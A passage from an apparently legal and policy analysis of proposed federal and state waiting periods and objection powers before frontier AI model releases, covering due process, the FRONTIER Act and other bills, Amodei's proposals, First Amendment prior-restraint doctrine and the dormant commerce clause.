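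The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to decide how much process is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. A 30-day wait that Congress imposed on every covered model would not require individual hearings, because the law would apply to all developers. An objection singles out one company, so that company should normally learn the reasons and have a chance to reply beforehand, or soon afterwards in an emergency.

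The FRONTIER Act broadly follows this pattern for emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. The developer could then ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

### Reasons a court can check, and in time

A court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored important evidence or did not explain how the evidence supports its conclusion. An objection based only on a model's size would fail this test. Officials would need to explain what the model could do, who might use it to cause harm and why the developer's safeguards would not prevent that.

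Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act requires more than the general law does. A final order must contain the Secretary's written finding and its factual basis. If the department has published methods for assessing the danger, the Secretary must apply them first and attach the results. Every order must describe its restrictions, state what would lead the Secretary to lift them and, if the developer could fix the problem, explain how. Neither Anthropic in June nor OpenAI during the staggered launch of GPT-5.6 had a comparable set of findings and conditions to work from.

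Some of the evidence may be classified, as the government's cyber benchmark already is. Congress would need to let judges examine classified evidence privately and require the agency to give the developer a summary of it. Otherwise, the developer could not contest the most important part of the case against its model.

Ordinary court review would be too slow to help the developer much. When Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, it sent any challenge straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. The court expedited the case but still took seven months, from May to December 2024, to rule on TikTok's petition. A 90-day objection would have expired long before that ruling.

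Congress could require a judge to decide within two weeks whether to suspend an objection, with the full decision to come later. Making the objection lapse if the judge missed the deadline would be riskier, because a developer could then release a dangerous model only because the court was busy. The FRONTIER Act sends cases to the federal district court in Washington and then to the appeals court, but Trahan's summary mentions no deadline for either court.

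### What the federal bills would do to a release

The main proposals differ in whether they would delay every covered release or let officials stop only some releases.

| Proposal | Would every covered release have to wait? | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Yes, for government testing, with no fixed period reported | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | No | Release can go ahead |
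| Senate draft (September 2026) | None reported, and no text published that month | Release can apparently go ahead |
| Sanders–Casar bill (September 2026) | Advanced development would pause until federal rules were in place | The pause continues |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | None reported | Release can go ahead |
| Gottheimer bill (November 2026) | Yes, for 30 days and possibly 60 | Release can go ahead |

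An earlier Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks before deployment. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed a few weeks later when that Congress ended.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, followed in 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its model and would face steep daily fines. On this description, developers would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass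 them, so the department could delay a release by testing slowly but could not block one because of alarming results. The sample clause instead limits how long officials have but lets them act on what they find.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

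The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as part of the same framework, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats as co-sponsors (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill copies much of California's approach. A developer would have to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model, so it could publish on launch day.

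The FRONTIER Act would let officials do much more about a particular model than California does. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would report at least every six months and have 72 hours to alert the Secretary after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by a final order lasting up to 90 days.

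Suppose the example developer's evaluator reaches such a finding on 25 August and alerts the Secretary on 27 August. A provisional order issued the next day would last until 12 October, and a final order starting then would last until 10 January. The Secretary could delay the model's release for more than four months, or longer after a new finding. But if the evaluator's next report was not due until November, the developer could release the model on 1 September before anyone outside the company had assessed it. An evaluator can report sooner if it learns of a danger, but the bill does not require it to examine each model before release.

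The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This restriction might not have prevented the export-control order of June 2026. Lutnick relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, and the government could argue that this is a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk.

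Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would be the only agency that could seek to halt a model, and the federal district court in Washington would decide whether to suspend it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the order would take effect at once and the developer would have to contest it. This difference could matter a great deal in the last days before a launch, because Anthropic's draft, unlike merger law, apparently gives officials no waiting period in which to go to court.

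The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both proposals would allow intervention only for imminent risks of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by a leading lab has caused harm on that scale. Officials might use either power very rarely, and only after a danger had become obvious.

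Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a further bill in September. It would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block some releases, subject to challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the senators had not agreed on how much power the government would have. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts on testing.

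Of the federal proposals with known terms, only Gottheimer's clearly combines a fixed wait, a power to act on the results and release by default. It would give the NSA less time than the sample clause appears to allow, because the agency would have to do its own evaluation within the 30 days instead of starting from the developer's test results. The possible 30-day extension would partly offset this.

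### Amodei's outline for legislation

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for stronger powers than his company's draft contains. In June he called for rules that would have let the government reverse a release as well as block one, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a limit on the pace of frontier AI generally.

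The testing would be mandatory, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry it out. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the government should be able to block any release, internal training or internal use that poses "an unacceptable risk to the public". He wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary and secret judgements.

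This differs from Anthropic's October draft in two ways. An unacceptable risk need not be imminent, so officials could act earlier. An administrative process suggests that an agency would decide first and any court case would follow. But the published accounts of the outline include no period when a developer must hold a model back while officials decide. If testing had to finish before release, developers would have to wait for it, but Congress would still need to set a deadline and say what happens if officials miss it.

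Amodei proposes a fixed waiting period, but for a different activity. He is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with no human involvement. A company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing this wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) explains that researchers would use the time for safety tests and better security. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

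If the waiting period starts when training ends, the example developer could not use its model to build a successor until between 30 August and 29 September. Its staff could use the model for other work from 1 July, and the wait would not affect the public release on 1 September. But if the period lasts the full 90 days, a rival developer could buy access to the model and use it in its own AI research for most of September, while the original developer still could not. To prevent this, Congress would have to apply the restriction to customers too, and the developer would have to find out what they were doing with the model.

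Anthropic has adopted a shorter version, barring its new models from research on future models for 14 days after training. Safety work is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These steps show that a leading developer can tolerate some delay, but a company can drop a voluntary rule when a competitor catches up. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not a complete solution, because a single defecting company could endanger the public.

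### Objections to the outline

Some critics think a wait of two or three months is too short. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said Amodei's proposals would not stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Common Dreams, which reports his remarks, also cites Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so judging models one at a time will fail and give companies an official endorsement.

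Westover and Sheffield's argument applies to any objection window. An agency might stay silent because it found no danger or because it did not know how to look for one, and customers could take its silence in either case as a sign that the model was safe. The sample clause lets officials act after release, which reduces this problem only slightly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar conclude that Congress should ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause development of advanced AI until it passes comprehensive rules.

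According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave well but does not discuss the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to shape the rules in their own favour. Amodei's call for a well-defined process partly answers the first complaint, but how well that process worked would depend on its standards and the people who apply them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the outline but doubts that risk reports and tests would have much force, because companies could tailor them to satisfy the law.

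Bullock agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for what it proposes. He points out in Common Dreams that the only federal bill the company has promoted is its own October draft, which would let the government act only in cases of imminent catastrophe. Based on the available record, his criticism is fair. Anthropic could answer it by publicly supporting a bill that contains the power Amodei describes.

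### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Bills that Congress has not passed, including the FRONTIER Act and Gottheimer's bill, will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has said that AI will be a top priority, Stanton reports.

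President Trump remains the main obstacle, since he has rejected calls for regulation and could veto a bill. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects Trump's administration to veto anything Congress enacts and considers a bipartisan approach possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may be willing to cooperate. However, conservative opinion did not shift at once. In the National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

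A bill with some Republican support has the best chance of passing, and the FRONTIER Act already has three Republican sponsors. It would let officials stop a dangerous model through emergency orders, which would require stated reasons, time limits and a hearing. Adding a 30-day wait before release would be a small change to the text, but it would affect every covered launch, and the Republican sponsors have not proposed it.

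## Whether holding back a model restrains speech

Even if Congress enacted a waiting period, a developer could challenge it under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The developer would probably argue that the wait is a prior restraint, a government bar on expression before it happens. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided whether this argument protects the release of a frontier model. Legion LegalTech's suit over the June export-control order ended before a judge ruled.

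American courts are much more hostile to prior restraints than to punishment after publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the U.S. Supreme Court described a "heavy presumption" against them. Six years later, in the Pentagon Papers case, it refused to stop the New York Times from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the test in such cases is whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

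Applied to frontier models, the developer's argument has three premises:

1. Publishing a model's code or weights is speech, or the text the model produces is.
2. A waiting period forbids that speech in advance.
3. No exception to the rule against prior restraints applies.

*Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), published in the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, made a similar argument when it called the June export controls "a prior restraint or a licensing system". Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, also thinks the First Amendment raises the most important legal questions in AI. But in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he warns supporters that they need to move beyond the slogan that code is speech.

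### Computer code and model weights

The slogan "code is speech" comes from the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, online. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the restrictions on publishing were unconstitutional. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* recounts that the court then withdrew this opinion to rehear the case, but never finished the rehearing because regulators had loosened the rules. The case therefore gave developers no binding appellate ruling.

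In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an encryption case, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code as "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas" about programming (quoted in Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*). But the court also told judges to consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it.

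In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be both expressive and functional. Eric Corley had published a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. The court upheld an order forbidding him to post it, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Regulators can cite *Corley* to show that a court can bar the publication of code. But the judge who issued the order had first held a trial and found that posting the program broke the law, whereas a waiting period would apply before anyone had found anything wrong with the model.

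All three cases concerned code that programmers can read, whereas a model's weights mean little to a human reader. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly serve as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher agree, comparing weights to object code, which the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion did not protect, but they expect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss to be protected. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether the First Amendment protects weights.

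A law against publishing model weights could restrict speech even though people can't read the weights. Nobody reads the numbers in a digital music file either, yet a law against publishing the file would restrict the music. The comparison helps developers only if a model's output is also speech.

### The text a model produces

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that holding back a model restrains speech, relying partly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In that case the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The majority treated a company's choices about which posts to show as a form of expression. Barthold thinks AI developers make similar choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse to do.

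The comparison is imperfect because a social media company selects from posts that people have already written, while a developer cannot foresee most of what its model will write. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT calling Paul the best Beatle, an opinion that the user and everyone at OpenAI might reject. The article concludes that such answers are hard to understand as one human communicating with another, but accepts that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

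Developers have a stronger argument based on their users' rights. Barthold cites Supreme Court decisions protecting people's right to receive information, whatever its source. Sunstein's *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024) also finds that restrictions on AI can raise serious constitutional issues if they affect human speakers, listeners or readers. On this view, a court would not have to decide whether a model itself has rights.

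The first court to face the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech did not decide it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights. But *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the judge was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*. That article contrasts *Garcia* with *Walters*, in which the court applied ordinary defamation law as though a chatbot's output were a publisher's speech.

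In September 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexualised images of people. The judge found that the balance of interests weighed "heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises what appears to be the same ruling for counting it against xAI that the company waited almost three months to sue. A developer that wanted to stop a 30-day wait would have to sue much faster, probably before filing its notice.

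Developers can plausibly argue from these rulings that users' access to a model deserves some protection. The rulings do not establish how much, and none concerned a delay before a frontier model's release.

### Open weights and paid access

A waiting period restricts different activities depending on how a developer releases its model. If the developer plans to let anyone download the weights, the wait stops it from publishing a file, much as the encryption rules stopped Bernstein. If it plans to keep the model on its own servers and sell access, the wait stops it from opening a service, and its free speech claim depends mainly on the answers its customers would have received.

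Charging for access does not defeat that claim, since newspapers and books also cost money. But the delay may be easier to justify because it leaves other ways to communicate. In the example, the company could still publish research about its model and criticise the regulator during August, while its customers kept using older models.

The developer's claim to be publishing something is therefore strongest for open weights. But the government's case for checking a model before release is also strongest there, because lawyers at Paul Weiss point out that action after release may not succeed with open-source models.

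### Whether danger justifies the restraint

Courts have occasionally allowed the government to stop a dangerous publication. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge barred a magazine from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

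The judge in that case considered a single article, whereas a waiting period would cover every model above the compute threshold. The government could hardly show that each one would cause immediate and irreparable damage. A court that applied the Pentagon Papers test to an automatic 30-day wait would almost certainly strike it down.

The government would therefore want the court to apply the more lenient tests used for licensing schemes and rules that do not depend on content. Mark and Scher expect this to work for a licensing regime with proper safeguards. They note that since *Bernstein*, courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does, including software that simulates nuclear reactions and files that help people make untraceable guns.

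Testing whether a model can break into a power company's network measures what the software can do, but testing whether it will explain how to make a pathogen examines the information in its answers. Mark and Scher accept that a court might call a rule based on the second kind of test a restriction on content. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

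Mark and Scher find some support for the government's position in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let Congress bar a charity from teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The decision suggests that courts may accept a risk of future harm as a compelling reason. But the charity wanted to help known terrorist groups, whereas an AI developer would offer its model to the public, most of whom would use it harmlessly.

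### What the film cases require

Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a state board before showing them. Ronald Freedman showed one without doing so, and the state convicted him. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction because Maryland's procedure gave film-makers too little protection. It did not forbid all advance review, but set three conditions:

- the censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film;
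- any restraint before a court rules must preserve the existing situation and last for the shortest period compatible with sound judicial procedure;
- a court must promptly make a final decision.

In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court applied these conditions to a Chicago film ordinance. The justices found the city's administrative process too long, since it took 50 to 57 days before anyone went to court. They repeated that a censor must issue a licence or go to court "within a specified brief period".

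The U.S. Supreme Court was more permissive in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for park events of more than 50 people. Officials had to decide within 28 days and could refuse a permit only on 13 listed grounds, according to MTSU's encyclopedia of First Amendment law. Because the permits did not depend on what people planned to say, the Court exempted them from the *Freedman* conditions. Officials still needed adequate standards, and courts had to be able to review their decisions effectively.

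The table applies the film conditions to the sample clause in the previous section.

| Feature | Sample clause | What *Freedman* would probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 30 days from a complete notice, with one possible pause | A short limit on the whole process before the agency goes to court |
| Burden | The agency must show a serious risk by substantial evidence | The government must prove its case to a judge |
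| Objection | The agency can block release for up to 90 days | The agency must quickly ask a court to block release |
| Silence | Release can go ahead | The same |

The example developer first filed its notice on 20 July and could release its model on 4 September, 46 days later. That is close to the 50 days the Court rejected, although a judge might not count the five days the developer spent supplying missing test results. If the agency objected on 3 September, it could block the model until 2 December, 135 days after the first filing, without asking a judge. That would very probably fail under *Freedman*. Representative Gottheimer's bill, which allows 30 days and a possible 30 more, could also run past the limit in *Teitel*.

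Under *Thomas*, by contrast, a 30-day review would look ordinary, and the agency could make its own decision as long as the developer could challenge it effectively in court. But cities require park permits partly because two large events cannot use the same lawn at once, and models do not compete for space. A judge might also find that an agency checking a model for dangerous answers was examining content. Congress would be wise to write a law that could survive *Freedman*. Vagle likewise recommends that any licensing regime for weights include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech.

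### Which designs are safest

A duty to notify without a wait carries the least First Amendment risk, but it still raises questions because it compels a company to speak. In *X.AI v. Bonta* (March 2026), a federal judge in California found that a state law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data was probably constitutional. He treated the summaries as commercial speech that helps customers choose between models, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). A confidential notice to a regulator would not help customers choose, so the government would have to defend it on somewhat different grounds. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe California as an early test case.

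Among rules that delay release, a short waiting period that gives the government no power to object looks safest. It would delay every covered model equally, and no official would judge a model's output. The government would still have to show that the delay achieved something, as in the EU.

If Congress wanted officials to be able to object to a release, it could copy merger law and make the agency ask a judge to block it. To satisfy *Freedman*, the agency would have to go to court within a short, fixed period, the government would have to bear the burden of proof, and the court would have to decide promptly. Limiting objections to narrowly defined capabilities, such as attacking power grids, would also make the rule look less like censorship.

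An approval regime with no deadline would be on much weaker legal ground, because officials could suppress a model by not answering. Secret or vague standards would weaken it further. The Cato Institute warns that a president could use such a power against a company he considered "too woke".

A regulator would face the most difficulty if it reviewed a model's opinions or values. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating the contents of the documents in which developers set out their models' values raises First Amendment problems. A regulator could also lose in court if it punished a company for its public statements. In 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's free speech rights by labelling it a supply chain risk after it criticised military uses of AI, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The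 Northern District Of California*. The ruling protects the company's own statements, not the release of its models, but a developer could cite it if an agency blocked a model in retaliation for criticism.

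## Limits on a waiting period set by a state

A state waiting period would face the same First Amendment objections as a federal one, plus two limits that apply only to states. The Constitution restricts how much a state may burden interstate trade, and Congress can override state law. Neither California nor New York currently lets an agency delay a release, so each would need a new statute to impose a 30-day hold. A carefully written hold would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge, but the wording that made it most likely to survive would also make it less useful.

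### The dormant commerce clause

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long read this power as limiting the states, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant commerce clause.

The dormant Commerce Clause is strictest about discrimination. A state can hardly ever favour its own businesses over competitors from elsewhere, so New York could not impose a waiting period only on out-of-state developers. It could impose the same waiting period on all developers, even if most of the companies affected were in California.

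Under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a judge still strikes down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to the local benefits the state claims for it.

Businesses also used to argue that a state could not pass a law whose practical effect was to control trade outside its borders. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) greatly weakened that argument. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in inhumane conditions, wherever the farm was. The producers, who did not claim that the law discriminated against other states, relied on an "almost per se" rule against controlling commerce elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule, according to NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023). Denning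 (2023), a law professor, concludes that extraterritorial reach is no longer a separate ground for striking down a law under the dormant commerce clause.

The producers also lost under *Pike*, but the justices who ruled against them disagreed about why. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant Commerce Clause* notes that a majority of the Court still supported the *Pike* test, although the Court told judges to use "extreme delicacy" before striking down a state law. According to the Federalist Society, Chief Justice Roberts thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden and would have sent the case back to the lower court. A developer challenging an even-handed state waiting period would therefore rely mainly on *Pike* and need to show a heavy burden on interstate commerce.

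### Edgar v. MITE

The closest precedent for a state waiting period for AI models is *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Illinois's waiting period for corporate takeovers.

The Illinois law applied to a bid for any company in which Illinois shareholders owned 10% of the shares. It also applied if the company met two of three conditions: it had its main office in Illinois, it was incorporated there, or at least 10% of its capital was there. The bidder had to notify the Illinois Secretary of State and the target company 20 business days before the offer took effect. During that time, the bidder could not put its offer to the shareholders, but the target's managers could campaign against it.

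If the Secretary did nothing, the offer could go ahead. But he could call a hearing on whether the offer was fair, and he had to call one if the target's outside directors or enough Illinois shareholders asked. The bidder then had to wait until the hearing ended, and the law set no deadline for that. The Secretary was supposed to decide within 15 days after the hearing, but he could extend the time without limit, and he had to refuse an offer he found "inequitable". The law therefore gave the Secretary a period in which to object, but a hearing could turn this into a requirement that he approve the offer.

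On 19 January 1979, MITE, a Delaware corporation with its main offices in Connecticut, began a bid for Chicago Rivet, an Illinois manufacturer. It offered $28 a share, about $4 above the market price. MITE filed the federal paperwork but ignored the Illinois law, and sued the same day to have that law declared invalid. On 2 February a federal judge barred Illinois from enforcing the law against the bid, and MITE published its offer three days later. MITE dropped the bid after examining Chicago Rivet's books, but the case continued because Illinois still wanted to penalise it for making the offer.

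Five justices held that the law failed the *Pike* test. Illinois had claimed the power to decide whether an offer "may proceed anywhere", although only 27% of Chicago Rivet's shareholders lived in the state. Blocking a bid could deprive shareholders across the country of the chance to sell at a premium and protect bad managers from being replaced.

The justices found little benefit to weigh against the Illinois law's burdens. Only the protection of the state's own residents counted, and a federal statute, the Williams Act of 1968, already gave them much the same protection. Illinois had also exempted companies buying their own shares, which undermined its claim that shareholders needed the extra safeguards. The Court called the remaining benefits largely speculative.

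Two other arguments won less support. Four justices thought Illinois had unlawfully regulated business outside its borders, since the law could apply to a bid even if the target had no shareholders in Illinois. Three justices thought the Williams Act displaced the Illinois law. Congress had refused several times to require advance notice of takeover bids, and these three concluded that Illinois was obstructing that choice by requiring 20 days' notice.

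States could still regulate takeovers after the decision. In *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Indiana law even though the lower court had found that it delayed bids by at least 50 days. Indiana's law left the choice to shareholders, whereas the Illinois law let a state official block the bid.

### What carries over to AI models

A California hold that delayed a launch nationwide would resemble the Illinois law, because California officials would decide when a company in Texas could use a new model. Other states could do the same, as Justice White warned in *MITE*, noting that 37 states already had takeover laws. If several states each set a waiting period and could pause it to ask questions, a developer that wanted a single launch date would have to wait for the slowest state.

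California would have a stronger case than Illinois on benefits, because it would be trying to prevent deaths and attacks on infrastructure rather than unfair share prices. It could also argue that no federal statute yet gives its residents comparable protection. A fixed-length hold with release by default would avoid the open-ended delay that Illinois allowed. However, a court following *MITE* would count only the benefit to Californians and want evidence that officials could find and prevent serious dangers in 30 days.

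California could reduce the burden by applying the hold only to people in the state. Suppose the example developer files a complete notice on 10 August. It could open the model to the other 49 states on 1 September, as planned, and to Californians on 9 September. The developer could use internet addresses and billing details to block Californians until then, though some would disguise their location. This would be easier than checking nationality, which Anthropic could not reliably do in June. The law would also have to specify whether an app company in Nevada could use the model to serve customers in California.

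A developer that publishes a model's weights has no comparable way to confine a delay to one state. It could block downloads from California, but anyone who downloaded the file elsewhere could send it to someone in California. To comply reliably, the developer would have to delay publication everywhere, which would give the waiting period much the same national reach as the Illinois law.

A hold limited to Californians would protect them less than one that delayed the model everywhere, but the wider hold would burden other states much more. Under the limited hold, a criminal in another state could use the model to attack a Californian power company on 1 September, eight days before the company's own engineers could use it for defence. California's case for a hold would be strongest if officials used the time before the national launch to warn hospitals and utilities. But they could do that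 with early notice and no hold, if the law let them share what they learned.

A developer could also choose to delay its whole launch until California's period ended, because a single release date is simpler. After *Ross*, a court would probably be less troubled by that choice than by a law that forbade release in other states. The pork producers in *Ross* also had a choice, since they could have stopped selling in California.

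### A duty to publish and a duty to wait

A developer can satisfy the transparency laws in California and New York by posting largely the same report online on launch day, so a second state's publication duty may add little work. Writing the report takes staff time but doesn't delay the model's release anywhere. Under *Pike*, a state needs only a modest benefit to justify such a light burden. A waiting period is a heavier burden because it can cost a developer weeks of sales, and a second state's waiting period may add to the delay.

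This difference makes transparency laws easier to defend, but little evidence suggests that it is why the states chose them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* attributes SB 53's design to the need for evidence about AI risks, and neither Newsom's nor Hochul's reported objections to stricter bills concerned interstate trade. State lawmakers have had more visible reason to worry about the federal government.

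### Federal pressure without a new statute

A valid federal statute overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. Congress can say so in the statute, or a court can infer it when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress meant to achieve. An executive order cannot override state law by itself.

Republicans first tried to override state AI laws through Congress. They put a ten-year moratorium on such laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

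President Trump then issued an order on 11 December 2025 telling the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. It would probably have to challenge a waiting period with arguments such as those in *MITE*, because Congress has not passed a law on frontier releases.

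The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement would only set out the commission's view, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would not have to accept it.

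A state may replace a challenged law before a court rules on it, as Colorado did. The AI company xAI sued over the state's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department intervened in the case, according to Pillsbury (2026). On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The litigation may have influenced the legislature, but it did not settle whether the original law was valid.

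In Utah, the White House intervened while a bill was still in the legislature. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had proposed requiring safety plans and incident reports from developers above the same 10^26 threshold that California uses. In a letter on 12 February 2026, the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia later unseated a sitting senator in his party's primary. The letter had no legal force, but a bill with a waiting period would probably have provoked at least as much opposition.

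### Foreign affairs and export controls

Federal power over foreign affairs can also displace state law. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions and given the president discretion over them, and the Massachusetts law undermined that discretion.

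A safety hold that applied equally to every model and customer would be much harder to challenge on this ground. A developer could also obey both the hold and an export-control order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026 by keeping the model back from everyone. Waiting would not violate an export licence either, because a licence permits a company to export but does not require it to. California's hold would be easier to challenge if it set different waits for customers from different countries, or if it delayed early access to a model that the federal government had promised allies.

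### What Congress has proposed

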